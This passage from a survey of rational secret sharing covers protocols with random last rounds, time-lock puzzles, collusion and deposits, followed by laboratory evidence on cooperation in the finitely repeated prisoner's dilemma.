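Players take a partner's silence as a sign that the previous iteration was real, and the partner can exploit this. If player 1 quits in iteration 3, player 2 answers 9 and may act on it. The same can happen in Kol and Naor's version with a random speaking order. If player 1's list has an entry for iteration 2 but she stays silent, player 2 takes the entry he has just broadcast to be the secret.

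Kol and Naor acknowledge that a malicious player could do this, but argue that a rational one never would, since she wants to learn the secret above all else. This assumption is not always reasonable. A firm that has paid for half of a geological survey might prefer its rival to drill in the wrong place, even if that meant the firm could never read the survey.

Uᶠ is the payoff of a player who doesn't learn the secret but makes the other believe a false one. If Uᶠ is 2 in the running example, a player who quits in an early iteration gets 3 if the iteration is real and about 2 if it is fake. Both are more than the 1 she gets by following the protocol, so no value of β deters her. This problem doesn't arise with simultaneous messages and recognisable secrets, because a player whose partner withholds a share ends up with no secret instead of a false one.

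Asharov and Lindell proved that when two players speak in turn, no protocol can work for every size of Uᶠ. At every point, each player can work out what she would answer if the other fell silent. If she could only have the right answer or none, she would know that she had the secret as soon as she had any answer. Because the players speak one at a time, one of them would reach this point first and could quit while the other still had nothing. The protocol therefore needs false candidates to hide the real one. But if quitting has any fixed chance of leaving the other player with a false answer, a player gains by quitting once Uᶠ is large enough.

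If the dealer knows Uᶠ, he can prevent the attack. In Asharov and Lindell's protocol, some iterations are completely fake, and the player who might be misled knows which ones. If his partner quits after one of them, he gives no answer. Fuchsbauer and colleagues note that the same method works with their protocol and keeps the shares short.

Suppose that each fake iteration is completely fake with probability α. A player who quits during the fake iterations then gets Uᶠ with probability 1−α and otherwise U−. To deter her, the dealer needs

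1−α < (U − U−) / (Uᶠ − U−).

If Uᶠ is 2, more than half of the fake iterations must be completely fake. De and Pal, in *Achieving Correctness in Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, give the same limit for α itself, but this can't be right because it would allow a protocol with hardly any completely fake iterations, in which quitting would nearly always mislead the other player.

The marks also help the players find the real iteration, because each player can rule out the iterations marked as completely fake. Suppose the dealer marks 80% of the fake iterations for each player, independently, and Uᶠ is 2. Quitting in a fake iteration is then worth 0.2·2 = 0.4. Ignoring lucky guesses, a player in an unmarked iteration should continue only if it is real with probability below 3/13. Since the marks make an unmarked iteration more likely to be real, β must be below about 0.057, and a run takes about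 19 iterations on average.

The dealer also has to estimate Uᶠ correctly. If it is actually 6, quitting in a fake iteration is worth 1.2, and the same protocol fails from the start. De and Pal think that this payoff is harder to estimate than the others, because people understand the effect of knowing a secret better than the effect of believing a false one.

### Secrets that a player can recognise

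The delayed signal only works if the players can't tell a real secret from a fake one by themselves. Suppose the secret is the key to an encrypted copy of the survey, and player 1 already has the encrypted file. In every iteration she can try her candidate on the file before she replies. In iteration 3 her candidate, 7, opens the file, and she quits without sending her message. She has the same advantage as the last speaker in the version with an active dealer, and lowering β doesn't remove it.

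The same problem arises if the secret is the survey itself, because a random candidate would look like gibberish. The protocol is safe only for secrets that look random and that a player cannot test. Fuchsbauer and colleagues believe that such situations exist, but many practical uses of secret sharing involve decryption keys or passwords, which people can usually test.

Kol and Naor's schemes for players who speak in turn are also vulnerable to outside information, and Asharov and Lindell proved that this is unavoidable in this setting. When messages are simultaneous, outside information does no harm, because each player has to send her message before she sees the candidate secret.

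### Candidates that take time to open

Lysyanskaya and Segal (2010) found a way around this result by limiting how fast a player can check a candidate. According to De and Pal, who build on their work, the dealer encrypts the values so that anyone can open them, but only after a certain amount of computation. Each message is due before that computation can be finished. A player who checks her candidate before replying therefore misses the deadline, and the other player concludes that she has quit.

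De and Pal use the same delay to protect players against false secrets without knowing Uᶠ. The dealer draws a random number r and splits the secret with a polynomial of degree r−1, so r shares are enough to recover it. Each player receives one extra share, called the checking share. The players then recover one more share per round, without knowing how many they need.

With the line 7 + 3x from the first example, r is 2, and the checking share can be the value at 3, which is 5. After one round the players have only the share 10. If they assume that one share is enough, they get a constant polynomial, whose value at 3 is also 10. This doesn't match the checking share, so they know that 10 is not the secret. After two rounds they have 10 and 2, find the line, and get 5 at 3, which matches.

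A player whose partner quits early can therefore test her value and reject it if it is false. A false value can pass the test only by chance, which is very unlikely when the prime is large. The delay prevents the last speaker from using the checking share to recognise the real round in time to quit. The players continue to exchange messages while their computers open the earlier ones. Other outside information about the secret still breaks the protocol.

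Researchers have proposed two kinds of delay. Lysyanskaya and Segal's method requires many accesses to a computer's memory, whose speed varies less between machines than that of processors. Knapp and Quaglia, in *Fair and Sound Secret Sharing from Homomorphic Time-Lock Puzzles*, prefer puzzles that take a long series of calculations, which a player can't speed up by using several processors at once. They argue that with memory-bound methods, players need a lot of computation to check each other's work. A player can also combine several of Knapp and Quaglia's puzzles into one and solve only that.

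All these protocols need a deadline longer than the slowest honest message takes and shorter than the fastest player needs to open a candidate. Unlike the delayed signal, they therefore don't work on networks with unlimited delays. Suppose honest messages can take up to five seconds and the dealer chooses puzzles that take an ordinary computer a minute. A player with a machine twenty times faster can then open her candidate in three seconds and still reply in time.

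## What must be known about the players, and what if some collude?

To set β, the dealer has to know U+, each player's payoff from learning the secret alone. If the dealer assumes that U+ is 3 and sets β to 1/4, a player whose U+ is really 5 expects 1.25 from withholding her share and only 1 from sending it, so she withholds it.

Halpern and Teague saw this problem in their own protocol. They pointed out that the designer can choose a parameter low enough to deter everyone without knowing the exact payoffs, and they thought this reasonable in practice. But they ended their paper by asking whether a single protocol without such a parameter could work for all payoffs.

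Setting β very low to be safe makes the protocol slow, and Reyzin notes that it also has to finish in a reasonable time. A dealer who doesn't know whether U+ is 3 or 100 must plan for 100, and a run then takes more than 100 iterations on average instead of just over three. He can't solve this by asking the players, because someone with a U+ of 100 would say 3, wait for the dealer to set β to 1/4, and withhold her share for an expected payoff of 25.

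### Why two players need a protocol that fits their payoffs

Asharov and Lindell answered Halpern and Teague's question by showing that, for two players, no single protocol works for every U+, even if messages are simultaneous. The number of rounds has to grow with U+, as Kol and Naor had also argued.

Suppose the secret is too long to guess and the same protocol works for every U+. The protocol always ends, so at least half of all runs end within some number of rounds, M. M can't depend on U+, because the protocol doesn't.

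After each round, each player has an answer that she would give if the other fell silent. Both answers are almost certainly wrong before the first round and right at the end, so every run has a first round in which at least one answer becomes right. If it is player 1's, she could have stayed silent in that round and still heard player 2's message, since the two send at the same time. She would then have the secret, and he would be left with his wrong answer from the round before.

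In at least half of all runs, this happens to one of the two players within the first M rounds. There are 2M combinations of a player and a round, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/(4M) or more. If that player plans from the start to be silent in that round, her expected payoff is at least U+/(4M) when U− is 0. She does better to cheat once U+ is more than 4M times U.

With an active dealer and β = 1/4, more than half of runs end within three iterations. The argument then shows that the protocol must fail for some player once U+ exceeds 12. The bound is loose, since the protocol already fails above 4, but it has the right form. The number of rounds any two-player protocol needs grows at least in proportion to U+, and the protocol with a constant β takes only a few times as many rounds as this minimum.

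### How a third player removes the temptation

With more players, one protocol can work for all payoffs, because the others can finish without the player who cheats. Suppose three players need all three of their shares to recover the secret. In each iteration, they run a joint computation that splits either the secret or an invalid value into new shares, any two of which are enough to recover it. All three players then broadcast their new shares.

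As in the earlier case with a spare share, player 1 gains nothing by staying silent in the real iteration, however much she values being the only one to know the secret. If she stays silent in a fake iteration, she ends the cooperation. Cheating is therefore worse than following the protocol for any β below 1, as long as a blind guess is worth less than U. The players could use β = 1/2 and finish in two iterations on average, whatever the value of U+.

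The original threshold still protects the secret, because two players can't start the joint computation without the third. But two players who secretly cooperate can now cheat safely. Players 2 and 3 can combine their new shares before the broadcast and stay silent only when the shares give a valid value.

To guard against k colluding players out of t, the new split must require at least k+1 shares, so that the colluders can't read the value early, and at most t−k, so that the others can recover it without them. Both are possible only if k is less than t/2. With ten players, a new split that needs five shares is safe against any four of them.

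Asharov and Lindell showed that this limit can't be raised. If a protocol for ten players resisted coalitions of five for every U+, two groups of five could run it as if each group were a single player. This would give a two-player protocol that works for every U+, which is impossible.

### What it means to resist a coalition

A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no player gains by deviating alone. The lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* give an example in which every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can do better by both switching to 1.

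Abraham and colleagues therefore used a stronger notion. A set of strategies σ is a k-resilient equilibrium if, for every group of at most k players, every joint plan τ and every member i of the group,

uᵢ(the group plays τ, everyone else plays σ) ≤ uᵢ(everyone plays σ).

A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. The condition fails if any member of the group does better, even if all the others do worse. It therefore covers a group that sacrifices some members' payoffs for the sake of one, and also one person who holds several shares under different names.

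According to the slides, games do not generally have such equilibria for k above 1, but Abraham and colleagues proved that secret sharing and joint computation have them. They assumed only that the players prefer to learn the result.

Gordon and Katz's protocol with an active dealer is k-resilient for every k below t, because a group that small faces the same gamble as one player alone. The version without a dealer can resist only coalitions that its joint computation also resists. Reyzin notes that the unconditionally secure computation she considers tolerates coalitions of at most a third of the players.

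Any t players can still recover the secret on their own, and Reyzin considers whether the designer could prevent this by controlling how they communicate. The designer might open channels only by appointment, and only if every shareholder attended. Reyzin objects that this defeats the purpose of secret sharing, which is to let t people recover the secret when the others are away or uninterested. She prefers channels that open once, at an announced time, for whoever turns up. Neither arrangement works if the players can also telephone each other.

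### The spare point

A coalition can also become stronger when more people take part than the protocol requires. Fuchsbauer and colleagues found this problem in the larger-group version of their delayed-signal protocol.

The dealer picks a polynomial whose value at zero is the secret and assigns each player a point on it. He masks each point with the number that its owner's function produces in the real iteration, then publishes the masked points. In every iteration, the players send their numbers for that iteration and use them to unmask the points. The unmasked points lie on the dealer's polynomial in the real iteration and are random in a fake one. A player who needs t points always has exactly t, and some polynomial of the right degree fits any t points, so she can't tell the real iteration from a fake one.

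Suppose three shares are enough to recover the secret and four players are present. Players 1, 2 and 3 run the protocol while player 4 only listens, and players 3 and 4 are colluding. The secret is again 7, the arithmetic is modulo 11, and the dealer's polynomial is 7 + 2x + x².

| Iteration | Points of players 1, 2 and 3 | Candidate secret | Fourth point on the same parabola | Player 4's actual point |
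|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fake) | 3, 8, 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 (real) | 10, 4, 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Players send their numbers in order, so players 1 and 2 have already sent theirs before player 3's turn. Players 3 and 4 can work out their own numbers at any time, so together they have all four points and can check whether one parabola fits them. In iteration 2 it doesn't, so player 3 sends his number as usual. In iteration 3 it does, so he sends nothing. He and player 4 then have the 7, while players 1 and 2 fall back on the 1 from iteration 2.

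Lowering β doesn't deter the colluding players, because they never quit in a fake iteration. With eleven possible values, four random points fit a parabola one time in eleven, but with numbers as long as a cryptographic key they almost never do.

To avoid spare points, the dealer prepares a separate instance of the protocol for each possible number of participants from t to n, and the players use the one for their number. If four are present, the polynomial has degree three and all four points are needed to find it. Any four points fit some polynomial of degree three or less, so players 3 and 4 have no spare point to use as a check. Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol then resists coalitions of up to t−1 players, however many take part. For Shamir's eleven scientists, any six of whom can open the cabinet, the dealer prepares six instances.

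This assumes that all the colluders take part. If only three players are present and player 3 has a friend among the absent shareholders, the friend can supply the fourth point and the attack works again. To prevent this, Fuchsbauer and colleagues prepare an instance for every possible set of t players, and the first t players present run the one for their set. For the scientists this means 462 instances, with each scientist taking part in 252, which matches the 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist that Shamir invented his scheme to avoid.

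### Players who want something else

Colluding players still want the secret, but some shareholders may not. Reyzin points out that Halpern and Teague's protocol can't tolerate even one player who is uninterested, irrational or has unexpected payoffs, and the same is true of Gordon and Katz's. Suppose that 100 players are present, 50 shares are enough, and one player never sends hers. At β = 1/4, the first iteration is real one time in four, and the other 99 learn the secret. Otherwise, they see that a share is missing and stay silent for good. This punishment deters selfish players from withholding shares, but it also lets any participant end the protocol. In Shamir's original scheme with honest players, her absence would have made no difference.

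Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos designed their protocol for groups made up only of selfish and malicious players. It protects the selfish players against an adversary who controls up to ⌈n/2⌉ − 2 of the n players, for example three out of ten. The adversary learns nothing beyond what the result reveals, but can still make all the selfish players stop, so that nobody learns the result. Abraham and colleagues also extended their results to groups that include some players with unexpected payoffs.

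Ong and colleagues contrast their work with that of Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos and that of Abraham and colleagues, who took guarantees already possible among purely selfish players and preserved them in a mixed group. Ong and colleagues used a mixed group to get something that neither a selfish majority nor a malicious one allows by itself.

### Relying on a few honest players

Ong and colleagues' two-round protocol works because the group that speaks second probably includes at least one honest player, who will answer if everyone in the first group has sent a share. The players don't need simultaneous messages or a random last round.

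The designer also needs to know much less about the payoffs. Ong and colleagues assume that a player's payoff is a gain from learning the secret minus a loss for each other player who learns it. Let ρ be the gain divided by the sum of the losses, and p the chance that nobody in the second group is honest. For a long secret and shares that nobody can forge, the protocol is an equilibrium if

ρ > 1/(1−p).

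In the earlier example with 100 players, 50 necessary shares and a 10% chance that each player is honest, p is about 0.0046. A player who gets 1 when everyone learns the secret then has a reason to speak in round one as long as her U+ is at most about 215. With a random last round, the dealer would need more than 200 iterations on average to deter a player with a U+ of 215. If each player has a 20% chance of being honest, the limit on U+ rises to nearly 90,000.

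This doesn't contradict the lower bound for two players, which assumes that both are selfish. The limit on U+ falls quickly as the second group shrinks. If all 100 shares are necessary, the second group is one person, who is honest with probability 1/10, and nobody in the first group has a good reason to speak. With two players and a U+ of 3, the second speaker must be honest with probability more than 2/3.

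Ong and colleagues suggest that people might follow the protocol out of "altruism or laziness". Laziness is more dependable if the players receive ready-made software, because a player who wants to cheat must first rewrite it. But the calculation assumes that each player is honest independently of the others and of her place in the order. For other cases, they propose that the dealer shuffle the order. A malicious player in the first group can still stop the protocol by holding back, and the theorem doesn't cover coalitions. Ong and colleagues write that their protocol is "admittedly far from achieving an end goal" that anyone would want to implement as it stands.

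### Deposits

A designer can also change the payoffs. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, a white paper from the company Orbs, describes a scheme in which players leave deposits with an escrow service that follows fixed rules, such as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The idea comes from Randao, a protocol for jointly generating random numbers, in which a participant who fails to submit her secret loses her deposit.

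Suppose each of two players puts down a deposit of 2.5 and loses it by staying silent. With the running payoffs, a player whose partner speaks gets 1 for speaking and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for silence. If her partner is silent, she gets 0 for speaking and −2.5 for silence. Speaking is better in both cases, so one exchange is enough, even if the players know it is the last. They don't need to send their messages simultaneously either, since the player who goes last would also lose her deposit by staying silent.

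The deposit has to exceed U+ − U, however, so the designer must still know U+. If it is 100, the players need deposits of more than 99. They can make do with less by combining deposits with a random last round. With a deposit of d, withholding is a bad bet if

β < (U − U− + d) / (U+ − U−).

At U+ = 100, a deposit of 49 raises the limit on β from 1/100 to 1/2, and the average run needs about two iterations instead of 100.

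Deposits are weaker against coalitions. If all ten players' shares are necessary and nine players collude against the tenth, only one of the nine has to stay silent. If each of the nine gains 0.5 by excluding the tenth, together they gain 4.5, more than the lost deposit of 2.5. Under Abraham and colleagues' definition, no deposit is large enough, because the eight colluders who speak gain and pay nothing.

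The escrow service must also be able to check who has sent a valid share. If the players post their shares on a public blockchain, anyone can recover the secret, so they have to encrypt the shares for one another and prove that they did so correctly. A player whose connection fails loses her money, just as a cheater does.

### When the secret is a means to something else

All these remedies assume that players want to know the secret and would rather that others didn't. Desmedt and Slinko (2019) object in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* that recovering a secret is usually one step in a larger game, and that the payoffs depend on what the secret makes possible.

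Halpern and Teague's preferences suit a secret like the location of buried treasure. If several heirs each hold a share of the secret and those who learn the location divide the gold, each heir wants as few others as possible to learn it. Desmedt and Slinko accept that the same preferences can apply to the result of a joint computation, or to a group that decrypts a message without a trusted person to combine the partial results.

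But a city council might split the key that releases money for a new park. Once enough members use their shares, everyone can enjoy the park, including those who did nothing. Desmedt and Slinko give member i a payoff of Nᵢ if the project goes ahead, and subtract c for burdens such as time or responsibility if she helped authorise it.

Suppose that any two of three members can release the money, the park is worth 4 to each, and taking part costs 1. If members 1 and 2 use their shares, they get 3 each, and member 3 gets 4. Either of the first two would get 0 by dropping out, and member 3 would get 3 instead of 4 by joining in, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of the other two pairs. Desmedt and Slinko prove that, under any rule about which groups may act, every smallest sufficient group is an equilibrium if each of its members values the project at more than the cost of taking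 part. All these equilibria survive iterated deletion.

Each member would prefer the other two to do the work, a problem that doesn't call for fake iterations or a random end. Everyone staying silent is also an equilibrium, since one share alone achieves nothing. If the members can't agree on who should act, each might act at random. The example has two equilibria of this kind. In one, each member takes part with a probability of about 0.85 and the project goes ahead 94% of the time. In the other, the figures are about 0.15 and 6%.

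In other cases, the designers of the scheme may want to let players stay silent. Desmedt and Slinko write that in the Soviet Union any two of three top officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile. An official who refuses is using the scheme as intended. Likewise, executives who each hold part of a company's signing key refuse to sign documents they think are harmful. They also never learn the key, because each applies a share directly to the document and someone else combines the results. The key is no use to them unless they plan to commit fraud.

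The objection therefore removes many of the most common uses of secret sharing from Halpern and Teague's problem, but not those in which the secret loses value as more people know it. Desmedt and Slinko also prove that no protocol works for Halpern and Teague's preferences when players speak in turn, but they assume that players send only real shares and that the game stops as soon as one of them learns the secret. Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol meets neither condition, since its players exchange masks and continue for one more iteration after the real one.

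Even where the original preferences apply, the payoffs depend on how the players use the secret after the protocol ends, so the dealer has to predict that use to choose β. The firm that alone can read the geological survey profits only when it bids for drilling rights. If its rival can see the bids and copy them, being the only one to know may be worth 1.5 instead of 3, and β could be as high as 2/3. If the bids are sealed, the advantage lasts and β has to stay below 1/3.

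## Do people's choices unravel, and does a random end prevent it?

A dealer who relies on a random last round assumes that players would stop cooperating if they knew which round was last, and that they will cooperate if they don't. Economists have tested both assumptions by having people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dresher and Flood ran the first such experiment in 1950, with two economists as subjects. They and later experimenters found that people sometimes cooperate even when they know the number of rounds, although standard theory predicts that they never will, according to *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017).

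### The dilemma with a random end

In every round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, he gets T and the other gets S, with T > R > P > S. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), paid students for points in games like this one:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
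|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 65, 65 | 10, 100 |
| Player 1 defects | 100, 10 | 35, 35 |

Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, so if both players know the number of rounds, backward induction leads them to defect in every one.

Suppose instead that another round follows with probability δ, so each round is the last with probability 1−δ. Both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating expects

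R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), or, after multiplying by 1−δ,

R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP.

This is the condition for sending a share, with R in place of U, T in place of U+, P in place of U− and 1−δ in place of β, except that it allows equality. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation is an equilibrium only if the chance that a round is the last is at most 30/65, or about 0.46. So it is an equilibrium if the game ends with probability 1/4 after each round, but not if it ends with probability 1/2.

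The two conditions still come from different games. A player who defects in the dilemma gains T−R for certain and loses R−P in every later round, whereas a player who withholds a share gains only if the iteration is real, because players benefit from learning the secret only once. The games would match if the experimenter paid players only for the last round. Cooperating would then be worth R, and defecting now would be worth T with probability 1−δ and P otherwise.

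Players earn a payoff in every round of the dilemma, so a lower chance of ending gives them more to gain from cooperating. In secret sharing, it only makes them wait longer for the same reward. Faster play also helps cooperation in the dilemma. Embrey and colleagues cite experiments in continuous time from which Friedman and Oprea concluded that backward induction loses its force when players can react quickly, because a defector gains very little before the other player responds. In secret sharing, a quick response doesn't help against a player who withheld her share in the real iteration, because she already has the whole secret.

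### A partner who might not be selfish

Backward induction requires the players to be certain of each other's selfishness. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, examined what happens if player 2 thinks there is a small probability q that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. They set R to 1 and P to 0, and wrote a for T and b for S. Their argument is as follows:

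1. If it becomes common knowledge that player 1 is selfish, both players defect from then on and get 0 in every remaining round.
2. A tit-for-tat player never defects against someone who has just cooperated. A selfish player 1 who does so gives himself away, and gets at most a from the rest of the game.
3. With n rounds left, player 2 can expect at least qn + b if player 1 has not given himself away and player 2 cooperated in the last round. He only has to cooperate until player 1 defects, and then defect for good.
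4. If player 1 imitates tit-for-tat, he does almost as well as player 2. His expected payoff therefore also grows with n, and when enough rounds are left it exceeds a.

A selfish player 1 therefore imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain, however long the game is. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, this is 72 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players then defect only in the last 73 rounds, provided they don't choose an equilibrium when another would be better for both. Kreps and colleagues point out that the bound is loose.

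Cooperation also survives if player 2 knows that player 1 is selfish but player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Player 1 keeps pretending not to be selfish, and player 2 pretends to believe it because he gains from the cooperation too.

The same idea applies when the dealer announces that iteration 20 will be real if no earlier one was. Suppose that β is 1/4, the payoffs are 3, 1 and 0, and each player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will follow the protocol regardless of self-interest. In one equilibrium, selfish players send their shares in the first twelve iterations. From the thirteenth on, which only about 3% of runs reach, they sometimes withhold. A player who keeps sending shares therefore looks more and more likely to be honest, which makes it worthwhile to continue. The announced limit does little harm in this case, but it prevents cooperation from the start when the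 players are certain of each other's selfishness.

### An end that is not commonly known

Players can also be unsure how long the game is. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Experiments without a Commonly Known End*, gave each of two players a number. One was the true number of rounds and the other was five lower, and the players didn't know which they had. A player who receives 20 knows the game has 20 or 25 rounds. If the other player has 25, that player thinks the game may have 30 rounds, and that someone with the number 30 would allow for 35. Both know the game will end, but their numbers don't make the last round common knowledge.

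With Dal Bó's payoffs, this can stop the collapse. Suppose the game has 25 rounds, player 1 has the number 20 and player 2 has 25, and each plans to cooperate until he is sure he is in the last round. After round 20, player 1 knows that round 25 is the last, so he will defect then. Player 2 reaches round 25 without knowing whether the game has 25 rounds or 30. If he considers these equally likely, he expects 217.5 points from cooperating and 155 from defecting, so he cooperates. Player 1 therefore has no reason to defect before round 25.

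Neyman proved in *Cooperation in Repeated Games* (1999) that cooperation can still be an equilibrium when the players are much less uncertain about the number of rounds. They can be certain of it to within a fixed margin, and know it exactly with probability close to 1. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, has a similar result for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Their deadlines can be so closely related that the end is almost common knowledge. Kol and Naor's lists of different lengths work similarly, since each player's list limits how long the game can last, and neither player knows the other's limit.

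### Random and fixed ends in the laboratory

Roth and Murnighan tested random ends in 1978 with 121 subjects. According to Dal Bó, 19% cooperated in the first round when the game continued with probability 0.105, 30% when the probability was 0.5 and 36% when it was 0.895. *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Murnighan and Roth, 1983) used twelve games and 252 subjects. At the same probabilities, the figures were 18%, 37% and 29%, so the highest probability didn't produce the most cooperation. Dal Bó questions both experiments because the subjects played against the experimenter, who followed a fixed strategy, and because their pay wasn't proportional to their points.

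Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play one another for money. In half of the sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. In the other half, the number of rounds was fixed, and equal to the average length of the random games. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game. These are the cooperation rates from the fourth game onwards in each condition, when the subjects had some experience:

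| Average length | Random end, round 1 | Fixed end, round 1 | Fixed end, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 rounds | 46% | 35% | 11% |

In single-round games, people cooperated about 10% of the time. They cooperated more when the end was random than when it was fixed, even though the expected number of rounds was the same. In the last round of a fixed game, they behaved much as if they were playing only once. The differences also grew as people played more games. In the four-round games, cooperation fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth.

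Dal Bó also used a second set of payoffs, with 75 for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection. When a coin toss decides whether play continues, defecting is worth 72.5 per round with these payoffs, so cooperation is an equilibrium. With the payoffs in the first table, defecting is worth 67.5 and cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the second set and in 3% with the first. People cooperated more where the inequality held, but even there most pairs did not cooperate.

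Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found much less difference. Eighty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played in pairs, each in one game of at least 22 rounds. With payoffs of 1,000, 800, 350 and 50, cooperation is an equilibrium with a random end only if the game continues with a probability of at least 4/13.

| What the players knew | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
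|---|---|
| The game ends after round 22 | 41.8% |
| The game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51.1% |
| After round 22, it continues with probability 1/6 | 60.0% |
| After round 22, it continues with probability 5/6 | 61.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the two random ends gave almost the same result although only one meets the condition. But with ten pairs per group, a real difference of twenty points could easily go unnoticed. Among the pairs who knew which round was last, one cooperated in all 44 choices and another in only one. Knowing the end clearly reduced cooperation in the last three rounds.

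Normann and Wallace also report an objection from Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich, who argue that backward induction still applies to laboratory games with a random end because the subjects know that the experimenter can't go on forever. Kol and Naor have the same worry about cryptographic keys that a player could eventually find. Dal Bó's results suggest that people give such a distant end little weight, since his subjects treated the random games differently from the fixed ones.

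### How slowly cooperation unravels

Embrey and colleagues explain much of the variation by how much a player has to trust her partner. They assume that the partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects, and they measure the trust required as the probability of the cooperative type that makes both strategies equally good for her. In Normann and Wallace's 22-round game with a known end, this probability is only about 3%, because the possible gains from cooperating for so long are much larger than the loss from being betrayed once. So it is not surprising that many of their students cooperated.

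To separate this measure from the number of rounds, Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. Defecting against a cooperator paid 63 in one version and 87 in the other, where the cooperator also lost more. The rates are from games 16 to 30:

| Rounds | Payoff for defecting alone | Trust needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in the last round |
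|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87 | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| 8 | 87 | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| 4 | 63 | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| 8 | 63 | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The games in the two middle rows require the same trust, and their first-round cooperation rates are not statistically different, although one game has twice as many rounds to reason back through. Embrey and colleagues take this as evidence that longer games produce more cooperation because players have more to gain from it, not because they find the backward reasoning harder.

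Their experiment also shows why earlier studies disagreed on whether experience increases cooperation. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a certain round, as long as the other player does, and then to defect. This raises cooperation in the early rounds, but players also learn to defect a little before their partners do, which lowers it in the later rounds. In the eight-round game with the lower temptation, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier by only about one round for every ten games.

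To see where this would lead, Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject learned and used the estimates to simulate 1,000 games. In that same version, more than 80% of the simulated subjects were still cooperating in round one by the last game. In the other three, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

Mao, Suri and colleagues (2017) observed people for much longer, with 94 subjects playing up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier in the game, but after about a week it stopped moving. About 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators" who did not take part in the unravelling. Kreps and colleagues' argument needs only a small chance of meeting a cooperative player, and here the chance was large. Andreoni and Miller tested that argument directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993)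 and found that it predicted behaviour well.

### From dilemmas to secrets

The subjects in these experiments earned points in every round and had no secret to recover, but the results are still a reason for the dealer to set β well below the limit. In Dal Bó's second set of payoffs, a 50% chance of another round satisfies the condition for cooperation, but a player needs to be 87.5% sure that her partner will cooperate, and few pairs cooperated.

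The corresponding figure for secret sharing depends on how much a player minds the other learning the secret alone. With the running payoffs, and a payoff of −1 when only the other player learns the secret, player 1 should speak only if the probability that player 2 will follow the protocol is above β/(1−2β). This is 3/4 at β = 0.3, 1/2 at β = 1/4 and 1/8 at β = 1/10. The protocol is an equilibrium at all three values. But if people respond to risk as they did in the dilemmas, many more would speak at β = 1/10, where the protocol takes an average of ten iterations instead of the four it takes at β = 1/4.

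People may also misjudge the odds. When Dal Bó asked subjects to estimate the length of a random game, 92.7% gave the correct number or a lower one. A player who thinks a run takes 2.5 iterations on average, when it takes four, will act as if β were 0.4 and withhold her share. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) suggest that some subjects try to guess the last round and defect in it, which they call sniping. People can still make such guesses even though a constant β makes them worthless. In Dal Bó's games with a 1/4 chance of ending, cooperation fell from 46% in round one to 27% in round six, although he attributes part of the decline to players punishing earlier defections.

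Larger groups are likely to do worse. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) found that cooperation fell as the number of players grew, even though the theoretical condition for cooperation was the same for every group size. When exactly t players are present, the limit on β doesn't depend on the number of players either, but a player in a larger group has to trust more people. If ten players need all ten shares and each is 95% likely to follow the protocol, the chance that the other nine all do is only 63%.

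Mistakes also do more damage in secret sharing. Two people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating for a few rounds and then start again, but Gordon and Katz's protocol ends at the first missing share. If each of two players sends her share with probability 0.9 in every iteration, both learn the secret in only about 52% of runs at β = 1/4.

Players who use ready-made software would make far fewer mistakes of this kind, because the program decides in each iteration whether to send the share. The players decide only once, before the exchange begins, whether to run the program unaltered. The students in the laboratory had to decide again in every round, often with a recent defection in mind, so their cooperation rates are a poor guide to how many people would tamper with the program.
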